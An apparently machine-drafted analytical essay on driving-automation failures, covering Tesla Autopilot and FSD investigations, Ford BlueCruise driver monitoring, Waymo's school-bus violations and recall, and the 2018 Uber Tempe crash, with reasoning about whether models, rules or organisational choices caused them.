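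On 1 March 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm's access road in Delray Beach, Florida, without coming to a full stop. A Model 3 travelling at 69 miles per hour hit the truck's trailer. The car lost its roof, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that he had taken no evasive action.

In July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a truck turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, inspected the car and the scene. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency includes the crash among its Autopilot cases and concludes that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

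The Williston car used a camera and radar to detect vehicles ahead. Mobileye supplied the vision system in Teslas of that generation. After the crash, Mobileye said that emergency braking systems of the time were meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for vehicles crossing from the side. Later in 2016, Tesla began fitting new cars with its own vision system.

The NTSB's summary of the Delray Beach crash and NHTSA's account of the Warrenton crash don't describe the cars' sensors or name a supplier. The cars' ages are a good indication of which sensors they had, because Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

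| Crash | Car | Sensors | Vision system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | 2015 Model S | Camera and radar | Mobileye's |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | 2018 Model 3 | Probably cameras and radar | Probably Tesla's own |
| Warrenton, 2023 | 2023 Model Y | Probably cameras only | Probably Tesla's own |

So the same kind of crash probably happened with two companies' vision systems, with and without radar. But three crashes can't show whether the newer cars were less likely to hit a crossing truck than the older ones.

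Other traffic could also cross all three roads. According to the Williston car's manual, Autopilot's steering was for highways with entry and exit ramps, where trucks don't normally cross. If Autopilot had worked only on such highways, it would have been off in all three places, whichever vision system the car had.

### Overreliance and use outside the operating domain

The NTSB found that at both Williston and Delray Beach, the truck driver failed to give way, the car's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation, and Autopilot's design contributed by allowing that inattention. At Delray Beach, it also blamed Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA for not developing a way to check that manufacturers set such limits.

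Data from the car suggests that the driver at Williston relied too much on Autopilot. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him seven warnings to hold the wheel, six of which progressed to a chime. His last action was to set the speed to 74 miles per hour, almost two minutes before the crash. However, the NTSB could not determine why he wasn't watching the road just before the crash.

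Tesla enforced some limits on Autopilot and left others to the driver. Autopilot would not start unless the driver wore a seat belt, and it restricted the car's speed on some roads. The restriction to highways with ramps appeared only in the manual, so the driver could use Autopilot on any road with clear enough lane markings. Yet the car already used satellite positioning and map data to identify the type of road. It classed the highway at Williston as a "preferred" road and allowed speeds up to 90 miles per hour there, even though the highway had crossing traffic. Restricting Autopilot to preferred roads would therefore not have prevented the crash.

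In September 2017, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers prevent their systems from working outside the conditions they were designed for. SAE International's taxonomy leaves the driver to decide whether conditions are suitable for a Level 2 system. The NTSB argued that limits matter at least as much at Level 2 as at higher levels, because Level 2 systems can handle fewer situations. NTSB member Christopher Hart added that few owners read the manual, and that the road at Williston was arguably a "highway" as the manual used the word.

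Tesla had already changed the warnings in September 2016. Above 45 miles per hour, the new software warned drivers after two minutes with their hands off the wheel, or three minutes if there was a car ahead, and it disabled Autopilot's steering after repeated warnings. In the later Delray Beach crash, the driver had turned on Autopilot only about ten seconds before the crash, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, so a two-minute warning could not have helped him. Limiting where Autopilot worked could have helped.

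### Checking attention through the steering wheel

The Williston car measured torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel to check whether its driver was paying attention. The weight of a hand was enough to register. If the car detected no torque for long enough, it displayed a message, then sounded a chime, then a louder chime, and finally slowed to a stop in its lane. The driver could reset the sequence at any point by touching the wheel.

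The NTSB called steering-wheel torque a poor substitute for measuring attention, because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. In 2018, a Model X on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, who was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The NTSB reported that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the 60 seconds before the crash, but not in the final six.

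Some drivers also found the check easy to fool (AgriNews, 2023). In 2017, the NTSB listed models from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo that, like Tesla's, judged drivers' attention by steering torque.

### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA looked for wider patterns in an investigation known as EA22002. It reviewed 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 of them, mostly because another vehicle was at fault, the data were insufficient or the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

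- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard.
- In 145, the Tesla left a slippery road.
- In 111, the Tesla left the road after the driver had turned off the automatic steering by accident.

Thirteen of the frontal collisions were fatal, killing 14 people. In 109 of the frontal collisions, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 500 feet in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 crashes where NHTSA could examine the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

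These figures show that many of the drivers had time to act but did not, even though they had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. They don't show how often Autopilot users stop watching the road, because inattentive drivers are overrepresented in crashes. When an attentive driver brakes in time, there is no crash to review. People driving without assistance also sometimes brake late.

NHTSA found crashes with late or no driver action "across all Tesla hardware versions". This shows that the problem occurred with every version, but not how common it was with each. Suppose cars with old hardware drove 100 million miles on Autopilot and cars with new hardware drove a billion, and each group had 50 frontal collisions. Both versions would appear in the crash records, but the new one would have a tenth of the old one's crash rate. NHTSA did not publish the miles driven with each version,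 and Tesla didn't learn of every crash, so the analysis does not rule out that newer hardware prevented many crashes.

### Tesla compared with other manufacturers

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' partial driving automation. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to turn on and took a lot of control. Other manufacturers had also used the steering-wheel check, so it can't by itself explain why Tesla was an outlier.

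Autopilot differed from the other systems NHTSA tested in how it responded when the driver tried to help steer, and a better camera would not change that response. Autopilot resisted, and if the driver pushed harder it turned off its steering, while its cruise control could stay on. The other systems paused their steering and then resumed it automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It could also lead directly to a crash if a driver nudged the wheel, turned off the steering without noticing, and let the car drift out of its lane. In NHTSA's most detailed set of cases, 43 of the 55 crashes of this type happened within five seconds of the driver overriding the steering.

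The system's name may matter too. NHTSA noted that other manufacturers generally chose words such as "assist" or "team", while "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control.

The whole industry had trouble recognising crossing trucks in 2016. None of the companies that NHTSA contacted after the Williston crash had designed its emergency braking to stop for crossing vehicles. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes-Benz responded effectively to them. Tesla's vision was therefore not unusually poor in this respect, but the car's design gave drivers more opportunity to rely on it.

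Together, these comparisons suggest that design choices that stayed the same across several generations of hardware contributed to the crashes. The evidence would be stronger if NHTSA had been able to compare crash rates between manufacturers, but it decided against relying on a simple comparison of reported crashes, partly because manufacturers learn about crashes in different ways. Its finding is also based on reviews of individual crashes, tests of cars and the judgement of human-behaviour specialists.

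### Ford's camera-based monitoring

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which a camera that watches the driver's eyes, a possible alternative to checking the steering wheel, failed to keep the driver's attention on the road. The camera is part of Ford's BlueCruise, a partial driving automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways.

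On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in San Antonio, Texas, hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane of an interstate, killing the other driver. The Mach-E's driver had been looking at its built-in screen, with only short glances at the road. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars on an interstate in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired, had probably been using her phone, and was travelling at 72 miles per hour through roadworks with a limit of 45. In both crashes, the car in front of the Mach-E had swerved around the stopped vehicles moments earlier, but neither Mach-E driver braked or steered.

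Ford's system warned drivers who looked away for too long, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. If such a system warns after five seconds, a driver who keeps alternating between four seconds on a screen and half a second on the road will never get a warning, despite watching the screen almost 90% of the time. A system that added up the time spent looking away over the last half-minute would detect this. The NTSB wants monitoring to account for such patterns.

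The camera also could not detect whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object held in her line of sight. A driver could therefore read a raised phone without getting a warning, and the NTSB concluded that the Philadelphia driver could have done so.

Both crashes happened on interstates, so limiting BlueCruise to highways without cross traffic would not have prevented them. The NTSB (2026) criticised other design choices, which let drivers turn off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise hands-free and set the cruise control up to 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. The NTSB thought Ford's collision avoidance system would have been more likely to warn the Philadelphia driver sooner, or reduce the force of the crash, if she had been driving at the limit.

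These two crashes show that a camera doesn't guarantee an attentive driver, but they don't show whether cameras work better than steering-wheel checks. To find that out, researchers would have to compare how often drivers look away under each system, with the same kind of automation and on similar roads.

### Why better automation can reduce supervision

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but ask people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The less often it fails, the less the people watching have to do, and the harder it is for them to stay alert. They also get less practice at the task they may suddenly have to perform.

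Experiments support part of this argument. In one that the NTSB cites (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people operated a flight simulation with an automated system that sometimes failed. They detected more of the failures when the system's reliability varied than when it stayed constant, which suggests that a consistent system can make people less watchful.

In a trial that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2020, ten people spent a month driving a Volvo that could steer within its lane. By the end, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The car hadn't changed, so the likely reason is that the drivers had come to trust it. The trial was small and didn't measure crashes, but together with the Tesla and Ford investigations,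 it suggests that the problem is not confined to one manufacturer.

Better automation can therefore fail to reduce crashes, just as the retailer's better model brought no gain once staff checked its refund offers less carefully.

### The 2023 recall

If weak driver monitoring caused many of the crashes, strengthening it without changing the car's perception should reduce them. Tesla's December 2023 recall might have tested this. Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis of the crashes, although NHTSA later described its own findings as consistent with Tesla's recall filing.

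The remedy was a software update. According to Tesla's filing, as Teslarati quotes it, the changes included more prominent warnings, extra checks when drivers used automated steering outside controlled-access highways, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still use Autopilot on other roads. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

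In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the remedy had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three types in cars that already had the update, and states that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also made changes outside the recall that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why the recall had not included them.

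The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they don't show that it had no effect. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types, or about 18 a month. At that pace, there would have been about 80 in the four and a half months between the recall and the query. But the lower figure may not reflect a real improvement. Some cars received the update later than others, and NHTSA may not yet have known about every crash.

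NHTSA's tests give a more direct reason to doubt the remedy. *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that the agency found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update, at least with the camera obscured. If the update didn't change when drivers were warned, continued crashes are not evidence that earlier warnings would fail. Likewise, if an AI model never learned its new objective, an unchanged failure rate is not evidence that the objective would fail, because the change being tested wasn't really made.

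The recall query appears to be still open in December 2026.

### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable system that can steer through city streets, stop at traffic lights and make turns. Despite its name, FSD is partial driving automation. NHTSA had three open investigations of FSD as of March 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

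In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in poor visibility, caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, and by then NHTSA was examining nine crashes, one of them fatal. The software is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it alerted the driver only just before impact or not at all.

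Tesla began improving this software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the improved version might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that a newer way of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the glare problem. As of March, NHTSA didn't know which cars had this method.

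This investigation differs from the Autopilot review because it is partly about what the car could detect. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's records in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar works better than cameras in fog and glare, so the move to cameras alone may have contributed to the crashes. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA thinks the document is relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras, but the request does not reveal the document's contents.

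The request could also fill some gaps in the Autopilot analysis. NHTSA asked for each car's hardware version, the miles driven each month with FSD, with Autopilot and manually, and any comparisons of how different versions performed. But it asked for the mileage by car model rather than by hardware version, so it may need more data to calculate a crash rate for each hardware version.

NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, this one into traffic violations. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most often, the car went through a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to correct the problem there.

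*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three more deadly crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on, though redactions in the federal records hide many of the details. A system that was on did not necessarily cause the crash. In a Texas case, a Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

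More broadly, Tesla replies to its critics that FSD is far safer than human driving. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) disputes this in a letter to NHTSA, citing a Reuters investigation and calling the analysis behind the claim weak and misleading. Even if the claim is true, it does not explain why these crashes happened, because a system can be safer on average and still fail repeatedly in the same way.

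### Would better perception have been enough?

One objection to blaming driver monitoring is that a car that recognised the truck in time would have braked, whatever its driver was doing. This is probably true of most of the frontal crashes. Both the car and the driver failed to respond to a hazard, so correcting either failure could have prevented the crash. The NTSB's findings about inattention therefore don't rule out the vision systems as a cause. The crossing trucks may have been hard for both Mobileye's system and Tesla's to recognise.

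But a manufacturer must choose a remedy before it knows what the next hazard will be. Software that recognises crossing trucks may still miss a stopped car at night or a vehicle hidden by glare, whereas an attentive driver can respond to many hazards the designers didn't anticipate. Restricting the system to suitable roads also avoids some hazards that the software would otherwise have to recognise.

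Better perception can make up for an inattentive driver if it improves enough. Suppose a car's automation misses 1 hazard in 100 and the driver fails to catch 1 in 100 of those, so 1 hazard in 10,000 leads to a crash. If drivers stopped watching, the automation would have to miss fewer than 1 hazard in 10,000 for the car to be safer than before, so its miss rate would have to fall more than 100-fold. A manufacturer that can demonstrate this may no longer need drivers to supervise, but others still have to make sure drivers are watching.

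The two Ford crashes show that perception can improve and still fall short. The NTSB found that the Fords' collision avoidance systems probably could not handle stopped vehicles when approaching them at highway speed at night. A recently issued federal safety standard covers such situations, so future cars should handle them better.

For some failures, improving the automation may be the only remedy. In the traffic violation cases, NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough warning to step in. If a car waiting at a red light suddenly drives into the junction, even an attentive driver may not have time to stop it.

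## Waymo's school-bus failures before and after the software fix

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, runs Level 4 cars with nobody on board to supervise them. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In late 2025 and early 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, both before and after the company changed its software to prevent it. The fix may have failed, but the cars passed buses for more than one reason, and the main software change addressed only one of them.

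NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, after a news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the car coming out of a side street and stopping beside a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that they had done this before.

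### A new predictor and an old rule

Waymo explained one cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025). Its driving software had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, when a car was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

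The failures began with the new predictor, so an engineer might blame the predictor. But a prediction alone doesn't move the car. The priority rule turned it into an illegal manoeuvre:

| | Moving out of the way comes first | Staying stopped for the school bus comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Old predictor | No known failures of this kind | Not tried |
| New predictor | Failures | Waymo's fix |

According to Waymo, the failures occurred only when the new predictor interacted with the old rule, so changing either one should have prevented them. The furniture retailer, by contrast, had to fix both of its overlapping faults.

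A good argument for changing the rule is that even a perfect predictor would lead to a violation under the old one. Even if the car really is blocking a city bus, the law requires the car to wait for the school bus. Going back to the old predictor would have left that fault in place, where a later release could expose it.

However, the predictor may also need repair. If it wrongly predicted that a bus loading children was about to pull away, the same mistake could affect other decisions, such as how much room the car leaves. Waymo did not say whether the new predictions were more or less accurate than the old ones. It could find out by comparing both sets with what the buses did next. It could also test the interaction by replaying recorded encounters in simulation with all four combinations.

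Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing buses. The company installed the fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The release also included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, so a fall in violations would not show how much the change in priorities had contributed.

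This fault may not explain all the earlier violations either. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, dated from 25 September to 14 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo's list therefore omitted at least seven of those, either because they had another cause or because Waymo had not yet connected them to this one. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026. The new predictor can't have caused any that happened before the August release.

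### Violations in Austin after the fix

Austin has unusually good records because all 519 of its school buses carry cameras. In a letter of 5 November, Waymo reported that software updates were in place. On 20 November, the district complained that five violations had occurred since the letter (School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). But the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the update. Some or all of the five may have involved cars with the old software, so they are weak evidence against the fix.

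Later violations are better evidence because the update had reached every affected car by then. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* reports a violation on 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and the NTSB mentions another on 14 January. The update therefore did not eliminate the violations.

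It is harder to tell whether the fix reduced the violations. The 19 before it happened over about 13 weeks, or 1.5 a week, and the six after it over just more than eight weeks, or 0.7 a week, so the rate seems to have halved. But if schools were closed for three of those eight weeks, for Thanksgiving and the winter holidays, the later rate was about 1.1 per school week, only a quarter lower. Chance could easily explain that difference, because if the rate per school week had stayed the same, six or fewer of the 25 violations would have come after the fix nearly 40% of the time.

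Comparing these figures also means assuming that Waymo's cars met about as many stopped buses each school week. If Waymo was expanding in Austin, the true improvement was larger.

Waymo argued in December that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and it refused the district's request to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). Waymo had received 24 violations by mid-January, compared with more than 7,000 that the district had issued to all vehicles. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, replied that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. Neither comparison accounts for the number of stopped buses encountered, which will be far higher for a whole fleet than for someone with one car.

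### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin initially stopped, as the law requires, for an oncoming school bus. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

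The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car and one behind it, and nobody crashed.

The priority rule plays no part in this account, so the car would still have passed the bus even if the November fix worked exactly as Waymo intended. The most obvious fault is the remote assistant's answer, and better remote assistance might have prevented the violation. Better perception might have too, because software that recognised the signals reliably might not have needed to request help. Waymo could also have set a stricter rule for acting on the answer, which might have prevented the violation by keeping the car stopped if its own sensors detected flashing lights, whatever the assistant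 said.

A camera on the bus can't distinguish this failure from the one Waymo described in its recall. In both cases, a car stops and then passes an extended stop arm, so a count of violations combines them. The count could stay the same even if the fix removed every failure of the kind described in the recall. Cars that used to drive on might now stay stopped and ask for help more often, and wrong answers from assistants could cause as many violations as the fix prevented. Waymo has not published how often its cars asked for this kind of help before and after the update.

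The causes of the other five violations after the fix are not public. The cars may also have had trouble detecting the buses' lights. In early December, Waymo took two cars to a district parking lot for a four-hour test with seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo said its work with the district included collecting data on light patterns and conditions, FOX 7 Austin reports. That suggests the company was at least checking whether its cars could recognise the signals. The district reported two or three more violations after the test.

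### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA kept the total confidential.

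The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so a majority of incidents after the fix doesn't by itself show that the fix failed. There were about 13 school weeks from 20 August to 17 November 2025, and about 50 calendar weeks from then until NHTSA opened the query, or roughly 35 school weeks after subtracting the summer and other holidays. If the number of cars and the rate of violations had stayed the same, about 73% of the incidents would have come after the fix.

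The number of cars probably increased too. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo had 2,000 fifth-generation cars, the December recall covered 3,067, and the query covers 2,895. If the average was 2,500 before the fix and 3,000 after it, and the incident rate did not change, about 76% of the incidents would have happened after the fix. Waymo's total fleet grew more, from just over 2,000 in September 2025 to 3,791 the following spring (The Next Web, 2026). But using the whole fleet would exaggerate the growth in exposure, because the query covers only about three-quarters of Waymo's cars (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

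Suppose NHTSA had identified 100 incidents. On these assumptions, three possible majorities would mean very different things:

| Incidents before the fix | Incidents after the fix | Change in rate per car per school week |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | Fell by 62% |
| 24 | 76 | Almost none |
| 10 | 90 | Nearly tripled |

The result depends heavily on when the count begins. During its first investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo for incidents going back three years. If the count also includes the previous school year, when Waymo might have averaged 1,000 cars, only about 61% of the incidents would come after the fix at an unchanged rate. Publicity may also have led schools and parents to report more of the later incidents, which would make the fix look less effective than it was.

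In reply to the query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March. If the incidents stopped when the citations did, all those after the fix happened within about 15 school weeks of it. At an unchanged rate, about 58% of all the incidents would then have come after the fix. So if a majority did come after it, the rate over those months was at most about 30% lower than before, and may have been higher. Waymo's reply therefore makes the November update look less effective, though it suggests that the cars improved later.

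That later improvement could be large. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.1 violations per school week, the district alone would have recorded about 22 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query. If it recorded none, the rule of three would put the upper limit for the true rate at about 0.15 a week. But this holds only if the cars kept driving in Austin when school buses were out and the district kept issuing citations as before. Citations can also miss incidents. Waymo found the first event it traced to the August release through its own monitoring, and that event led to no citation.

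To settle whether the fix worked, investigators would need to know:

- how many stopped school buses the cars met each week in each city
- the date of each incident and the exact software version in the car
- how each incident came to light, so that they can compare only those found in the same way
- whether a remote assistant was involved, what the car asked and what the assistant could see
- what the software predicted the bus and other vehicles would do, and whether the priority rule affected the decision
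- when Waymo made later changes to the software, remote assistance, or the places and hours in which the cars operated.

NHTSA has already asked for much of this in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), including how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which software it was running during each incident, and what part remote assistance played. NHTSA also asked for video of the incidents alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. Waymo's chief safety officer has mentioned "thousands" of encounters a week, but that figure is too vague for calculating a rate and may include buses that were moving.

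A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. As of early December 2026, the agency had not announced a result, and the NTSB had not determined the probable cause of the January incident.

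## When an organisation's choices are at fault

When Waymo's remote assistant wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals, the cause may have been one person's mistake or the way Waymo trains its assistants and acts on their answers. Only the second would be an organisational fault, and one wrong answer isn't enough to tell which it was.

To show that an organisation's choice caused a failure, an investigator must first name the specific decision. "The company was careless" is too vague, because nobody can work out what would have happened without the carelessness. The investigator must then say what would have happened under a different decision, and find evidence that the same model leads to fewer failures under other practices.

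The furniture retailer, for example, reassigned the two employees who used to check refund offers. Suppose it restores the check for a randomly chosen half of its chats and keeps the same model. If wrong offers reach customers in 2% of chats without the check and 0.4% with it, then four-fifths of the wrong offers in the unchecked chats reached customers because the check was removed. The model still contributes to these failures, since it drafts a wrong offer in 2% of chats in both halves, but the retailer could prevent most of them without replacing it.

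Investigators cannot rerun a fatal accident this way, so they have to rely on simulations, reconstructions, and comparisons with how other companies work or how the same company works afterwards.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving system installed. The system did all the driving on a mapped route, while an employee behind the wheel, the operator, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified the woman as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour:

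| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
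| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, but whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the record of where the object had been. It therefore treated her as a new object after each change, usually a stationary one. If a classification as a vehicle or bicycle lasted a little longer, the software predicted that an object in the next lane would continue along that lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only from their movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one.

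By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her, and stopping in time would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. In such cases the software held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could act. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The software didn't warn the operator when the delay began. It was designed to brake hard afterward only if that would prevent the collision, not merely soften it. By the end of the delay, it couldn't, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

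Removing the delay alone might not have helped much, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed to 30–35 miles per hour, or to 20–25 with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

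The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's. Uber's test group had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its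 head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against overreliance on automation as contributing factors. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian, who had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

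### Sorting the faults

Most of these faults could go under more than one heading:

| Fault | Most natural category | Case for a different one |
|---|---|---|
| The software never recognised a pedestrian | Model | Organisational choice: Uber knew the system was unfinished but tested it at 45 miles per hour at night |
| It ignored past positions after each reclassification | None: a rule in the software around the model | Model, if that means the whole perception system |
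| It did not expect people to cross outside crosswalks | Operating-domain assumption | Organisational choice: Uber trained its operators to expect them |
| It delayed braking and would not brake hard just to soften a collision | Objective | Organisational choice: Uber relied on the operator instead |
| Volvo's warning and braking were off | Organisational choice | Technical limit: the two systems interfered with each other |
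| Only one operator was in the car | Organisational choice | Individual conduct: she broke the rule against using a phone |
| There was no safety plan | Organisational choice | Background condition, with no direct link to this crash |

The assumption about crosswalks is especially hard to classify. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber therefore had plenty of evidence that the assumption was false. Continuing to rely on an assumption despite such evidence is also a decision.

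Changing the model might have prevented the crash if the new one had steadily recognised the woman as a pedestrian, because the software could then have predicted her path from her movement. But a model that made half as many mistakes might still have changed her classification several times, and the software would have ignored her past positions each time.

Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber's changes after the crash affected several of the faults in the table, so the simulation doesn't show which repair mattered most. Uber also ran the simulation itself, on an accident its engineers had already studied.

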